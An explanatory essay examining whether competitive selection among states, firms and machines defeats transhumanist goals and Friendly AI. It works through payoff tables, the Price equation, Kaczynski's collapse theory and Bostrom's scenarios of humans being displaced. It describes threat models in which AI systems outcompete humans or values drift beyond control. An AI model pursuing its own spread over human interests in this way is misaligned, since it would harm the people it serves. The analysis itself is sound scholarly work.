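# Can competition defeat transhumanism and Friendly AI? The argument and the replies

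## The projects, the argument against them, and how selection works

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Friendly AI is a related project to build a very powerful AI that promotes human values and keeps doing so as it grows more capable. Critics usually object that such plans are dangerous, impossible or wrong in principle. A smaller group of writers accepts that the technology may work and that its makers may mean well. They argue that these facts have little effect on the outcome, because competition among states, firms and machines determines which technologies and values spread, and nobody controls that competition.

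### What the planners hope for

In *The Transhumanist Declaration*, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) look forward to an end to ageing, involuntary suffering and confinement to one planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Declaration, later gave a fuller statement in *Transhumanist Values*. He treats human nature as a work in progress that people can remould through the responsible use of science and other rational means.

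Someone therefore has to use the science responsibly, and their decisions have to take effect and last. Baily and colleagues partly recognize this when they ask for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented" and concede that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value. But they do not discuss what happens when one group decides responsibly and its rivals don't.

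Friendly AI, an idea that goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the early 2000s, would do the steering in a single act. The designers choose the machine's goals, and the machine then keeps them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi gives some reasons this could work. Human values shift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI need not age. Error correction could preserve its goals in great detail, its owners could copy it, and someone could reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted.

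This depends on a large condition, because Assadi is describing a civilisation in which friendly AIs do most of the work, make the most important decisions and enforce the rules. A friendly AI that is only one competitor among many is no better placed than a well-meaning firm in a crowded market.

### The argument in six steps

The argument turns on two terms. Selection is the process by which variants that survive and spread better become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Fitness is how well a variant survives and spreads in a given environment, which has no bearing on how good it is. With those in hand:

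1. Many competitors exist: states, firms, communities, and perhaps one day machines acting for themselves.
2. They vary in what they want and in how they pursue it.
3. The variants that spread best are not the best by human lights.
4. Restraint costs competitiveness. A competitor that spends resources on anything besides its own spread loses ground to one that does not.
5. Nobody can stop the process.
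6. So the project fails. Whatever the planners intended, the future goes to whatever spreads best.

Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, accepts every step of the argument. The title of the first chapter of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, "The Development of a Society Can Never Be Subject to Rational Human Control", is a blunt statement of the fifth premise. Kaczynski also gives a version of the fourth. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, Kaczynski argues that natural selection works against groups that "waste" resources preparing for the breakdown of a larger system while that system still stands.

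Most other writers do not go this far. Bostrom accepts the first four premises but accepts the fifth only for a world in which no single power can overrule the competitors, and Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, takes a similar position. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems and thinks that unprecedented cooperation could still make the fifth premise false. Hanson and the philosopher Nick Land dispute the third premise in very different ways. Both think that what competition produces may be worth having. Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, who write about the long-run effects of AI, ask how large the disadvantage in the fourth premise is. It may be close to zero if agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do.

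Assadi lists three things that could each, in principle, stop the process: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and strong defensive advantage, where technology makes it much easier to keep what one has than to take it from others. Defensive advantage leaves all the competitors in place but removes the penalty for ignoring them, so it counts against the fourth premise at least as much as the fifth.

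The fourth premise, "Restraint costs competitiveness," is true whether restraint takes away half of everything a competitor owns or a negligible amount. The conclusion, at least as Kaczynski states it, has no such degrees. Much of the dispute is about how large the loss is and how long it has to take effect.

### The multipolar trap

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor gains by sacrificing something all of them value, so all sacrifice it and end up worse off. In a two-player example, suppose firms A and B both value careful safety testing, but it slows down whichever firm does it. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

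| | B keeps testing | B drops testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps testing | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps testing, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If B drops testing, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A gets one point more by dropping testing either way, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by keeping it. The firms don't need to be greedy or shortsighted for this to happen, since neither has a better move even when it can see the whole table.

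A small change to the payoffs in the table can be enough for both firms to stay careful. If an authority fines a firm 2 points for dropping its tests, dropping them yields 2 against a careful rival (less than 3) and −1 against a careless one (less than 0), so both firms test. Any fine above 1 point has the same effect. Even without an authority, customers might find out and desert a firm that cuts corners alone, so that the 4 becomes a 2. A firm facing a careful rival then does best to stay careful. Both firms could still end up careless, since a firm facing a careless rival still gains by being careless, but both staying careful is now a stable outcome too. The trap therefore depends on the order of the four payoffs, and whether a real rivalry has that order is a question of fact.

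### Selection outside biology

Unlike a trap, in which the players choose, selection can operate without anyone choosing anything, which is why the pessimists rely on it. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: the individuals in a population differ; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in what they contribute to later generations. Hendrycks calls these principles variation, differential fitness and retention.

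Lewontin's principles do not require genes. He pointed out that the correlation between parent and offspring could just as well be cultural, and that the principles cover any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability. Firms fit them reasonably well because they do business in different ways, carry most of their routines over from one year to the next, and grow at different rates.

Selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection still occurs, even though neither takes anything from the other. The slower strain does not shrink, but it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total population.

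In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be, contrary to what Lewontin's wording suggests. If tall people have more children in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even if height doesn't affect the number of children anyone has from then on. He also shows that a difference in the speed of reproduction can be enough for selection. If type A splits in two every day and type B every two days, each individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, but after ten days one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32.

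Godfrey-Smith's account answers most of the objection that talk of evolution is only a metaphor because people design firms and machines on purpose. He does not require variation to be random, and he draws no theoretical line between natural and artificial selection, since preference and choice play a part in many cases of both. Engineers can deliberately design a product, and customers can deliberately choose it, without anyone choosing the overall direction of the population it belongs to. He adds that selection may explain less where variation has a direction of its own, so the more of the variation planners control, the less is left for selection to explain.

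Test-tube experiments show how much fitness depends on surroundings. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with the raw materials for new copies and an enzyme that makes them. Lewontin reports that one mutant strand resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, the mutant would go from 1% of the mixture to 99% in about 52 minutes if the raw materials didn't run out. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

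The most famous product of these experiments is "Spiegelman's monster", a strand that had shed whatever the test tube made unnecessary and so outcopied its ancestor. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, takes it as a warning that as technology loosens the constraints on bodies and minds, those who drop the human traits that the constraints had made useful will outcompete those who keep them. The analogy has a gap, because the monster could lose so much only while an experimenter kept supplying the enzyme. What selection strips away depends on what the environment provides, and it is not obvious who would fill the experimenter's role for humans.

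### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to write all of this in one line, which he published in 1970. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives, it reads:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $z$ is a number that measures some trait, with the value $z_i$ for type $i$. It could be height, or the share of its income that a firm spends on safety.
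- $q_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $\bar{z}$ is the population average of the trait, $\sum q_i z_i$.
- $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- $w$ is fitness, here the number of descendants per individual of a type, and $\bar{w}$ is its population average.
- $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait: the population average of $(w_i-\bar{w})(z_i-\bar{z})$. It is positive when types with more of the trait leave more descendants.
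- $\Delta z$ is the difference between a type and its own descendants: $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$, where $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the descendants of type $i$.
- $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over the population.

The derivation is short. The share of the next generation that descends from type $i$ is $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$. The change in the average is therefore $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$, which splits into two sums:

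$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i + \sum q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)$$

The first sum is the change from types gaining or losing share. Substituting the expression for $q_i'$ turns it into $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$. The second sum is the change from descendants differing from their ancestors, and the same substitution turns it into $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar{w}$. Multiplying through by $\bar{w}$ gives Price's equation.

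Price meant his equation to cover "selection in general", and its algebra isn't specific to biology. The covariance term represents selection. The other term, as Frank stresses, covers everything else, including mutation, learning and even a bolt of lightning. This second term is more interesting in an argument about planners because it includes teaching, persuasion, law and the retraining of machines.

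The equation cannot settle the argument by itself. It is an identity, true of any two populations that can be linked as ancestors and descendants. Frank calls it a mathematical tautology, and two critics, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, have used the same phrase to suggest that it achieves nothing. Frank answers that it is valuable because it separates selection from other causes of change, which seems right. But an identity can't be used alone to forecast anything. This one covers a single step, and anyone who wants to follow a population for many generations has to assume what fitness will be in each.

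### A 1% advantage

Suppose a population has two types, and one of them, the variant, leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the other. Set $z=1$ for the variant and $z=0$ for the other type, so that $\bar{z}$ is the variant's share, $p$. If descendants always keep their ancestor's type, the second term is zero. *The Price equation program* (2018) then gives the change in $p$ as the covariance of fitness and type, with fitness rescaled so that its average is 1.

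With fitnesses of 1.01 and 1, the covariance is $0.01\,p(1-p)$. If the variant starts at 1% of the population, it gains about one hundredth of a percentage point in the first generation. At half the population, it gains a quarter of a point per generation, and then its growth slows because fewer others remain to displace.

For the whole journey it is easier to use odds. The ratio of variant to non-variant, $p/(1-p)$, grows by a factor of 1.01 every generation. It has to go from 1/99 to 99/1, a factor of $99^2 = 9{,}801$. The time this takes is

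$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln 1.01} \approx 924 \text{ generations}$$

| Variant's share | Generations | At 25 years each | At one a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 241 | 6,000 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 462 | 11,600 years | 15 months |
| 90% | 683 | 17,100 years | 22 months |
| 99% | 924 | 23,100 years | 2.5 years |

The human column suggests that ordinary genetic selection is too slow to be a pressing threat to a transhumanist project, since 23,000 years is longer than farming has existed. The threat is more serious for anything that copies itself quickly, as software can, because the times in the last column are much shorter. A larger advantage also speeds up the takeover, which needs only about 97 generations if the advantage is 10%. With a 1% advantage, a variant that starts as one in a million reaches 99% in about 1,850 generations, only twice as long as one that starts at 1%, so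 keeping a fast-spreading variant rare delays it less than one might hope.

All of these figures assume a constant advantage, which is a very strong assumption for institutions. Assadi observes that rapid technological change keeps such sweeps from finishing, because advantages at one level of technology disappear at the next. He also thinks the change may not stay rapid for ever. Selection within cells can also oppose selection between organisms. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that outcopies the normal kind inside cells but kills any mould that carries only the mutant. These effects balance, so both kinds persist.

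The figures also assume that nobody interferes. Suppose instead that someone turns a fraction $u$ of the variant's descendants back into the ordinary type every generation. The variant stops gaining once $1.01(1-u)$ falls to 1, at $u \approx 0.0099$, so a steerer only has to reverse slightly fewer than one in a hundred descendants. The hard part is making these corrections every generation (daily, in the fast case) and across every competitor, since the variant will keep growing wherever they are missing. The fifth premise denies that anyone can do this.

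### Three claims that people run together

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He says it might involve large side effects, a change in which kinds of actor dominate, or a change in what actors prefer. Writers on both sides conflate these three claims, although evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

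The claim in the payoff table is that competition makes everyone worse off. The players and their values stay the same, but every player loses something they wanted to keep. An enforceable agreement fully solves this problem, and all of them would have reason to sign it.

A separate claim is that competition replaces the people who hold good values. This can happen without anyone becoming worse off in absolute terms, as with the bacteria in the broth. A community that cares about art and leisure might live as well as ever while its share of the world's people and resources shrinks towards zero. An agreement is harder to reach in this case because the side that is gaining has no reason to want one.

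The remaining claim is that competition changes what existing firms and nations value, without any of them dying out or losing share. An observer can't tell from the average alone whether values or shares have changed. Suppose half a population devotes 50% of its effort to things other than growth, and the other half devotes 10%, for an average of 30%. If the first group shrinks to a quarter of the population, the average falls to 20%. If the groups keep their sizes and the first cuts its own figure to 30%, the average also falls to 20%. In the Price equation, the first change appears entirely in the covariance term and the second entirely in the other term. This division depends on the level one examines, because, as Frank notes, the equation nests, so change inside a group can be selection among its members. For example, a firm may become less scrupulous because its directors change their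 minds or because it keeps promoting unscrupulous managers.

The spread of farming, Assadi's own example, probably involved all three. Farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. The last group is the most troubling for a planner, because if competition has already changed what people want, those who later get a chance to stop it would use that chance for different ends.

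## Kaczynski: no society can steer its own development

Kaczynski's version of the argument is the most sweeping, because he allows no exception to any of its six steps. He murdered three people with his bombs and injured 23 others. His crimes do not settle whether his premises are true, and Moen (2019) argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that his ideas should be examined closely, because many people already know them and the worst outcome would be for them to spread without careful criticism.

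### Self-propagating systems

Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, defines a self-propagating system as one that "tends to promote its own survival and propagation". It can do this by growing in size or power, or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Examples include organisms, wolf packs, beehives, nations, corporations, trade unions and even loose groupings such as subcultures. In his account, the members of a group don't have to intend its survival; bees, for example, propagate their hive without intending to. He says competition doesn't require intent either, since plants compete when some replace others.

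This definition is broader than Lewontin's principles, which require reproduction, because it includes firms that grow without producing offspring. The difference does not defeat his argument, since growth can change the make-up of a population just as births can. But systems that grow by absorbing their rivals leave fewer and fewer competitors for selection to act on, which creates a problem later in his argument.

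He also needs a pair of terms for systems inside other systems. If A is a working part of B, then A is a subsystem of B and B is its supersystem, as a band of hunter-gatherers is a subsystem of its tribe. His seven propositions are, in paraphrase:

1. In any rich enough environment, self-propagating systems arise, and selection gives them ever more complex and subtle ways to survive and spread.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that chase short-term advantage and care little or nothing about what follows.
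3. Subsystems come to depend on their supersystem and on the particular conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
5. For human groups this limit is the most important one and the only consistent one, so some groups expand until they come close to it.
6. Modern transport and communication let some groups span the globe, and some systems would still do so if machines replaced people.
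7. Where distance is no obstacle, power collects in a fairly small number of global systems.

The argument depends mainly on Propositions 2, 3 and 7. Propositions 4 to 6 are mostly steps toward Proposition 7, and Proposition 1 serves mainly to show that new challengers would keep appearing under any settled world order.

His best illustration of Proposition 3, the least familiar of these, comes from biology. Any ancestors of land animals that kept their gills in case they had to return to the water would have used energy on a useless organ and lost out to relatives that dropped it. Whales drown if they stay under too long because they descend from animals that had lost their gills. He thinks groups that "waste" resources on preparing for a breakdown likewise lose out to groups that don't, so in the end hardly anyone could survive one.

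The collapse follows from these three points together. A few global systems compete without restraint, using very powerful technology, while everything alive depends on conditions staying within a certain range. Kaczynski finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" that the competition will not push conditions far outside that range and destroy all of the more complex systems, including complex organisms. He also cites researchers of industrial accidents, who find that catastrophic breakdowns are most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly linked, because a failure in one part spreads quickly to the others. The world has long been complex, but fast communication has only recently linked it tightly. He doubts that the few global powers could agree to stop competing and thinks even a unified world would soon divide again.

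Kaczynski even offers his theory as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have detected no other civilisations although there should apparently be many. If he is right, every technological civilisation would go through the same process and destroy itself. The lack of detections gives him little support, though, because it has many other possible explanations. In a footnote he calls the usual estimates of the number of civilisations "wildly overoptimistic", and a smaller number would make the lack of detections less puzzling.

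### The forest kingdoms

To explain Proposition 2, Kaczynski imagines a forested region divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land grows more food, so it can support more people and a larger army. Any kingdom that spares its trees out of concern for the future is conquered by a neighbour that doesn't. Reckless kingdoms take over the whole region, and they all collapse when the deforestation causes an ecological disaster.

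The example depends on how long selection operates. The systems best able to survive five years of competition are not necessarily the ones that would have done best over thirty years if left alone. A trait that is fatal in year 100 can still spread if systems with it win every contest before then.

This is sound, but the kingdoms end in ruin only if two further conditions hold. First, the reckless kingdoms must eliminate the careful ones before their own soil fails. Suppose each type starts with half the land, and the ratio of reckless to careful land grows by 3% a year. The reckless then hold 81% after 50 years and 99% after about 155. If their soil fails in year 155, almost no careful kingdoms are left. But if it fails in year 50, careful kingdoms still hold nearly a fifth of the region, with their forests standing, and can take over the rest.

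The other condition is that the damage must fall on everyone. Kaczynski's second example is two savings banks during a property boom. The one that invests heavily in property can pay higher interest, so it takes most of the cautious bank's depositors, but it goes broke when the bubble bursts. The cautious bank may also have failed by then, he says, but it may only be weaker. If it survives, selection over the whole period has favoured caution. Carbon dioxide is a better example for his argument than property loans because all countries share one atmosphere.

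In an appendix to *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski looks for real cases and admits that clear ones are hard to find. He thinks that competition of this kind contributed to the fall of the Classic Maya civilisation, though it was probably not the only cause. The American mortgage crisis that began in 2007 fits Proposition 2 better. Lenders made risky loans partly because their rivals were making them, and even Fannie Mae, a huge government-sponsored mortgage company, feared losing business to competitors. Many private lenders went bankrupt, and the government had to rescue Fannie Mae. Competition rewarded recklessness for a while, but the reckless firms then suffered heavy losses and the larger system survived, which is the opposite of what the collapse theory needs.

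He also calls the international agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, a "clear success". He says it succeeded because these chemicals mattered little to the economy and had substitutes, whereas fossil fuels are central to every industrial country. This explanation is reasonable, but it limits Proposition 2 to cases where restraint is expensive, so applying the proposition requires finding out how expensive restraint is in each case.

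### Planning and prediction

In the first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski considers the problem from the planner's side. He grants that short-term control sometimes works. Economists, for example, can predict some of the immediate effects of a change in interest rates, and can use such changes to influence inflation and unemployment. But over longer periods, he thinks "failure is the norm". The Athenian statesman Solon freed the peasants of Attica from something close to serfdom, and the resulting shortage of labour led the Athenians to buy and capture slaves from elsewhere. Prohibition in the United States cut drinking by 60 or 70 per cent, but it also gave criminal gangs an enormous new business.

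His theoretical explanation is chaos, which he illustrates with a simple formula:

$$x_{n+1} = A\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

If $x_0$ is between 0 and 1 and $A$ is 3.7, applying the formula repeatedly gives a sequence that never settles down, and a small error in $x_0$ soon makes the forecast useless. To predict the $n$th term, one has to know $x_0$ to within $10^{-kn}$, where $k$ is a constant, so predicting twice as far ahead takes twice as many correct decimal places. For this value of $A$, each extra place extends the forecast by roughly six or seven terms. Kaczynski thinks a modern society almost certainly contains some chaotic part that can affect the whole.

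Kaczynski argues that faster computers would not help. He cites an estimate that working out a rational system of prices for the American economy alone would require solving 60 trillion simultaneous equations. A society with enough computing power to solve them would be more complex than the one the equations describe, because its computers are part of it.

Steering does not require long-range prediction, however, and he knows this. Nobody can predict the path of a driverless car down a rough hillside, but a driver can avoid the worst bumps by correcting at every turn. He gives several reasons why a society cannot do the same:

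- People disagree about where to go.
- When they do agree, each may still gain by not doing their part, as in a multipolar trap.
- Leaders control less than they seem to. Franklin Roosevelt compared changing the US Navy to punching a feather bed, and Joseph II, in theory the absolute ruler of Austria, had to revoke many of his own reforms.
- Self-propagating systems grow up inside every large society and "circumvent all attempts to suppress them".

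He then supposes that a wise and all-powerful ruler somehow overcomes all this. Even then, he argues, each successor would steer in a slightly different direction, and over the centuries the society would wander.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can take a society to a distant destination of their choosing, but weaker reasons to doubt that anyone can avoid the worst bumps. Kaczynski lists Prohibition as a failure, yet Americans saw what it was doing and repealed it in 1933, which is the sort of correction the driver makes. He also counts Bismarck as a failure, partly because of a war that began 16 years after Bismarck's death, although Bismarck unified Germany and achieved most of what he set out to do. By that standard nobody could succeed. Kaczynski gives the same answer to transhumanists who want to rule out a few terrible outcomes as to those who want to run history to a plan,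 although the first group has a smaller task.

### Who would keep the immortals alive?

In *The techies' wet-dreams*, part of the same book, Kaczynski (2016) sets the collapse aside and supposes that technological society lasts indefinitely. He argues against futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expect to live for centuries or for ever by preserving the human body, merging with machines, or "uploading" their minds into computers. Kaczynski seriously doubts that anyone could copy a brain accurately enough for uploading, but he grants all three for the sake of argument.

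Kaczynski denies that people will do something just because it is possible and desirable. The world could already feed, house and treat everyone, yet billions of people still go without. Anyone who wants to live for a thousand years needs a larger system to keep them alive, and he thinks such systems support people only as long as doing so benefits the system. People must also be more useful, relative to the resources needed to maintain them, than any available substitute. They need more upkeep than machines, including food, housing, education, medical care and sleep, while a machine needs occasional repairs.

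He then applies this test to each form of immortality:

- **Preserved bodies** fail it once machines make better technical decisions than people do. The machines need no tact, no conversation and no feeling for art, because those skills have no use if the people are going anyway. He doubted that the leading organisations would ever need general machine intelligence enough to pay for it. That guess has aged badly, but the argument does not rest on it.
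- **Human-machine hybrids** keep their biological parts only until artificial ones do the job for less. Before that happens, competition strips out whatever makes the hybrid less useful, and he expects the losses to include love, compassion, ethical feeling and the desire for freedom.
- **Uploaded minds** face the same pressure. To stay competitive, they have to change until they have nothing in common with human minds as they are now.

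One objection is that governments and other organisations already support many people who are of no use to them, including the very old, the severely disabled and prisoners serving life sentences. Kaczynski replies that they do so because they still need everyone else. Most people feel compassion, which evolved because hunting and gathering bands did better when their members helped one another, and a system that treated the helpless brutally would offend the majority whose work it depends on. Self-interest matters even more, because people would bitterly resent a system they expected to discard them in old age. Once nobody's work is necessary, he argues, neither reason would apply, and selection would favour systems that get rid of people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion.

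This is the best part of his case because it explains why the care societies now give the old and the sick is weak evidence of how they would treat people in an economy that did not need human labour. His evidence that the change has already begun is much weaker. He cites cuts in pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe and rising poverty in the United States, but governments cut pensions for many reasons, and he himself expects "ups and downs".

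Kaczynski's reasoning also has a gap, because he writes as if a state or a company had interests separate from those of the people who vote in it or own it. If people own the machines and make the laws, they can live off what the machines produce. He would presumably answer that a rival with no people to support would grow faster and take over. That may be so, but it depends on whether such rivals exist and on how much of the machines' output people consume, and he estimates neither.

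Kaczynski also argues from the fossil record that any particular competitor, human or not, will probably lose, because about 99.9 per cent of all species have died out. He expects it to lose sooner if technological change keeps accelerating as Kurzweil predicts. But nobody managed the competition among those species, so the comparison assumes that nobody could manage it among future competitors, which is what he needs to prove.

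### Friendly AI in a sentence and an appendix

Kaczynski mentions the aim of Friendly AI by name but hardly discusses it separately. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he cites the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, as one of the bodies meant to ensure that artificial intelligence is "friendly" to humans. He dismisses this with his general claim that rival groups will develop technology to gain advantages over one another, and that their struggles will decide what it becomes.

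Kaczynski comes closest to the project in an appendix, where he imagines a supercomputer that rules society for ever according to fixed values. He grants for the sake of argument that someone could build it and that it would remain stable, which is much of what Assadi thinks an AI could offer. He then asks who would choose the values and how they would put the machine in power. He also argues that values precise enough to decide every case would produce many decisions that almost everyone found unreasonable, while vaguer values would let the machine justify nearly anything, so the stability would be lost. As evidence he cites American constitutional law, where two judges can apply the same test to the same case and reach opposite conclusions.

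Kaczynski's dilemma is a good reason to doubt that a short list of rules could govern a machine. But it proves less than he thinks, because flexible principles still exclude a great deal, and judges who disagree about hard cases agree about many easy ones. The dilemma also has nothing to do with selection, since a machine with absolute power has no competitors. Competition matters earlier, while several groups are racing to build the machine and each can gain by taking less care over its values.

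### How much the theory can bear

Kaczynski's argument starts from the principle that the systems best suited to survive tend to survive. He calls this "an obvious tautology", useful only for drawing attention to things people might overlook. Frank says much the same in defence of the Price equation. Kaczynski also admits that he cannot prove the seven propositions and offers them as intuitively plausible. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he goes further and accepts that "rational disagreement with our reasoning is possible".

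Kaczynski calls global disaster "a near certainty", but it requires at least five uncertain things to be true. Selection must reward recklessness even among global powers, power must concentrate in a few of them, no agreement between them can hold, complex life must depend on a narrow range of conditions, and the damage must exceed what such life can survive. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

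Two parts of the theory are also in tension. Kaczynski considers the objection that the cells of a mammal cooperate without any outside threat, so the parts of a world system might too. He answers that mammals come from lineages that passed millions of tests, over short and long periods, in populations that usually numbered in the millions. Global powers will number in the dozens or perhaps the hundreds, and each failure disrupts the whole world, so there will be few trials before a fatal one. But if selection among a few dozen powers is too weak to produce cooperation, it may also be too weak to ensure that the careful ones lose. He could reply that they became powerful by winning short-term contests, but what they do next would still depend largely on their leaders and institutions, where planners hope to have some influence.

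Hanson thinks Kaczynski is more clear-headed than most futurists, but in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory* he rejects his prediction of collapse for two main reasons. First, most large competitors he knows of spend a lot to prepare for rare disasters. Second, although events in one part of the world have affected the others for centuries, the world economy has never shrunk by half. A total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, enough to reduce a $100 trillion economy to about $93,000. He adds that the theory should be easy to test in small complex systems and that he knows of no test that supports it.

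The point about preparation is the stronger of the two. Kaczynski might say that companies prepare for disasters only because lenders, insurers and regulators give them incentives to. If so, institutions can reward foresight in the short term, and Proposition 2 no longer leads to ruin where they do. The economic record is weaker evidence, because only people whose world has not collapsed can consult it, and because the nearly instant global communication that worries Kaczynski is recent. The record still counts against the idea that close links between economies are fatal in themselves.

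Moen attacks the values behind the theory. Kaczynski says that people without modern medicine could accept the risk of disease "stoically", but he gives modern people no such credit for putting up with modern troubles. Kaczynski treats harms that technology causes as terrible and harms that it prevents as hardly harms at all. He leaves out, for example, that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen concludes that much of the apparent force of Kaczynski's evidence comes from this double standard, which Kaczynski never states or defends.

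Moen also finds it odd that Kaczynski, who thinks societies are unpredictable, is so sure that without a return to pre-industrial life, humans will either go extinct or live a managed existence like that in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Kaczynski's claim that it is safer to predict that a plan will fail than that it will work partly answers this objection. It accounts for his doubts about Friendly AI, but not for his forecast that nearly all complex life will die.

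The criticism of Kaczynski's values is convincing, but it does not refute most of his theory of selection. Someone who is grateful for antibiotics can still believe that competition puts groups that show restraint at a disadvantage. The case against immortality does not depend on Kaczynski's values either, because its standard is the transhumanists' own hopes. Moen himself accepts two of Kaczynski's worries. The first is that people cannot foresee what a new technology will do, as nobody foresaw that the printing press would set off the Reformation. The second is that even if they could, groups that held back would lose ground to groups that did not.

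### Without the collapse

If the prediction of total collapse is dropped, the explanation of the Fermi paradox must be dropped too, and Proposition 3 becomes a warning about fragility. Proposition 2 still holds where restraint is a serious disadvantage and the damage comes later and is shared. A modest version of the claim about planning also holds, namely that nobody can choose a society's distant future in any detail.

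Kaczynski's case against the transhumanists is almost unaffected, because it does not depend on Proposition 2. A system that valued people only for their work would have just as much reason to replace costly people with cheap machines if it planned centuries ahead. Hanson's point that large competitors prepare for disasters therefore does not answer this case, and he does not claim that it does. He credits Kaczynski with seeing that futurists too easily assume a fast-changing, competitive world will still need them.

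This case does need the fifth premise, that nobody can stop the process. Here that means no authority could prevent competitors from gaining by abandoning people, even by requiring all of them to keep supporting people. Kaczynski's examples of stubborn navies and disappointed emperors show that rulers find it hard to remake a society. Enforcing one rule on everyone is a narrower task, and he does not show that it is impossible.

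## Bostrom and Alexander: competition wins unless one power can overrule it

Bostrom wants the transhumanist project to succeed, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) he accepts that competition could remove everything people value from the world. He asks what it would take to prevent that, and thinks an authority could hold every competitor to the same rules, but only if it had no rivals of its own.

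Bostrom's claim is conditional. He does not say that the bad outcome will happen, and he sees no strong reason for or against treating it as the default. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after Voltaire's optimist Dr Pangloss. On this view, evolution has led from microbes to minds and technology from poverty to comfort, so both will probably keep leading somewhere good. Bostrom answers that the record might be luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to wonder about it would still live on one of the others. This is a good reason to distrust the record up to the arrival of intelligent observers, but a weaker reason to distrust the gains of the last few centuries, since people could already wonder about their origins in 1700. He relies mostly on the simpler point that a real trend can still end.

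### An economy with nobody in it

He supports this with two scenarios. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload their minds and copy themselves, and researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload rents time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and runs its life. Each purchase is sensible, and uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables, eventually lose out to uploads that outsource it.

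The result might be what Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society", a rich and very complex economy in which nothing is conscious. Most people already think that firms and states, however complex, matter only because of the people in them. Bostrom worries that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, though he has no objection to minds made of silicon.

The scenario depends on dismantled minds being more efficient than whole ones, and he concedes that they may not be. An arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case something like a human mind would remain the best unit. But human minds may be the best design only for brains, which nobody can copy or link together at high speed. The scenario also assumes that the new arrangements would lack consciousness, and his only argument for this is the comparison with firms.

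His other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", doesn't need that assumption, because the workers are conscious. They do nothing except dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and nothing guarantees that the tastes will remain an advantage. He considers whether art and play might survive as displays that use up resources, like a peacock's tail, but doubts that anyone should count on it.

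Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for beings that remain conscious and do things they value for their own sake. In both scenarios, agents that care only about their own spread replace these beings.

### Why present comfort is weak evidence

People are richer than ever, which seems odd if competition is so destructive. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium in human nature, in which people's desires no longer match what would spread their genes. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and hardly anyone does this. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries because people want few children and children take many years to grow up.

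He thinks both restraints could disappear. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, selection would probably favour people who wanted children for their own sake or disliked contraception. Cultural change could have the same effect sooner. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

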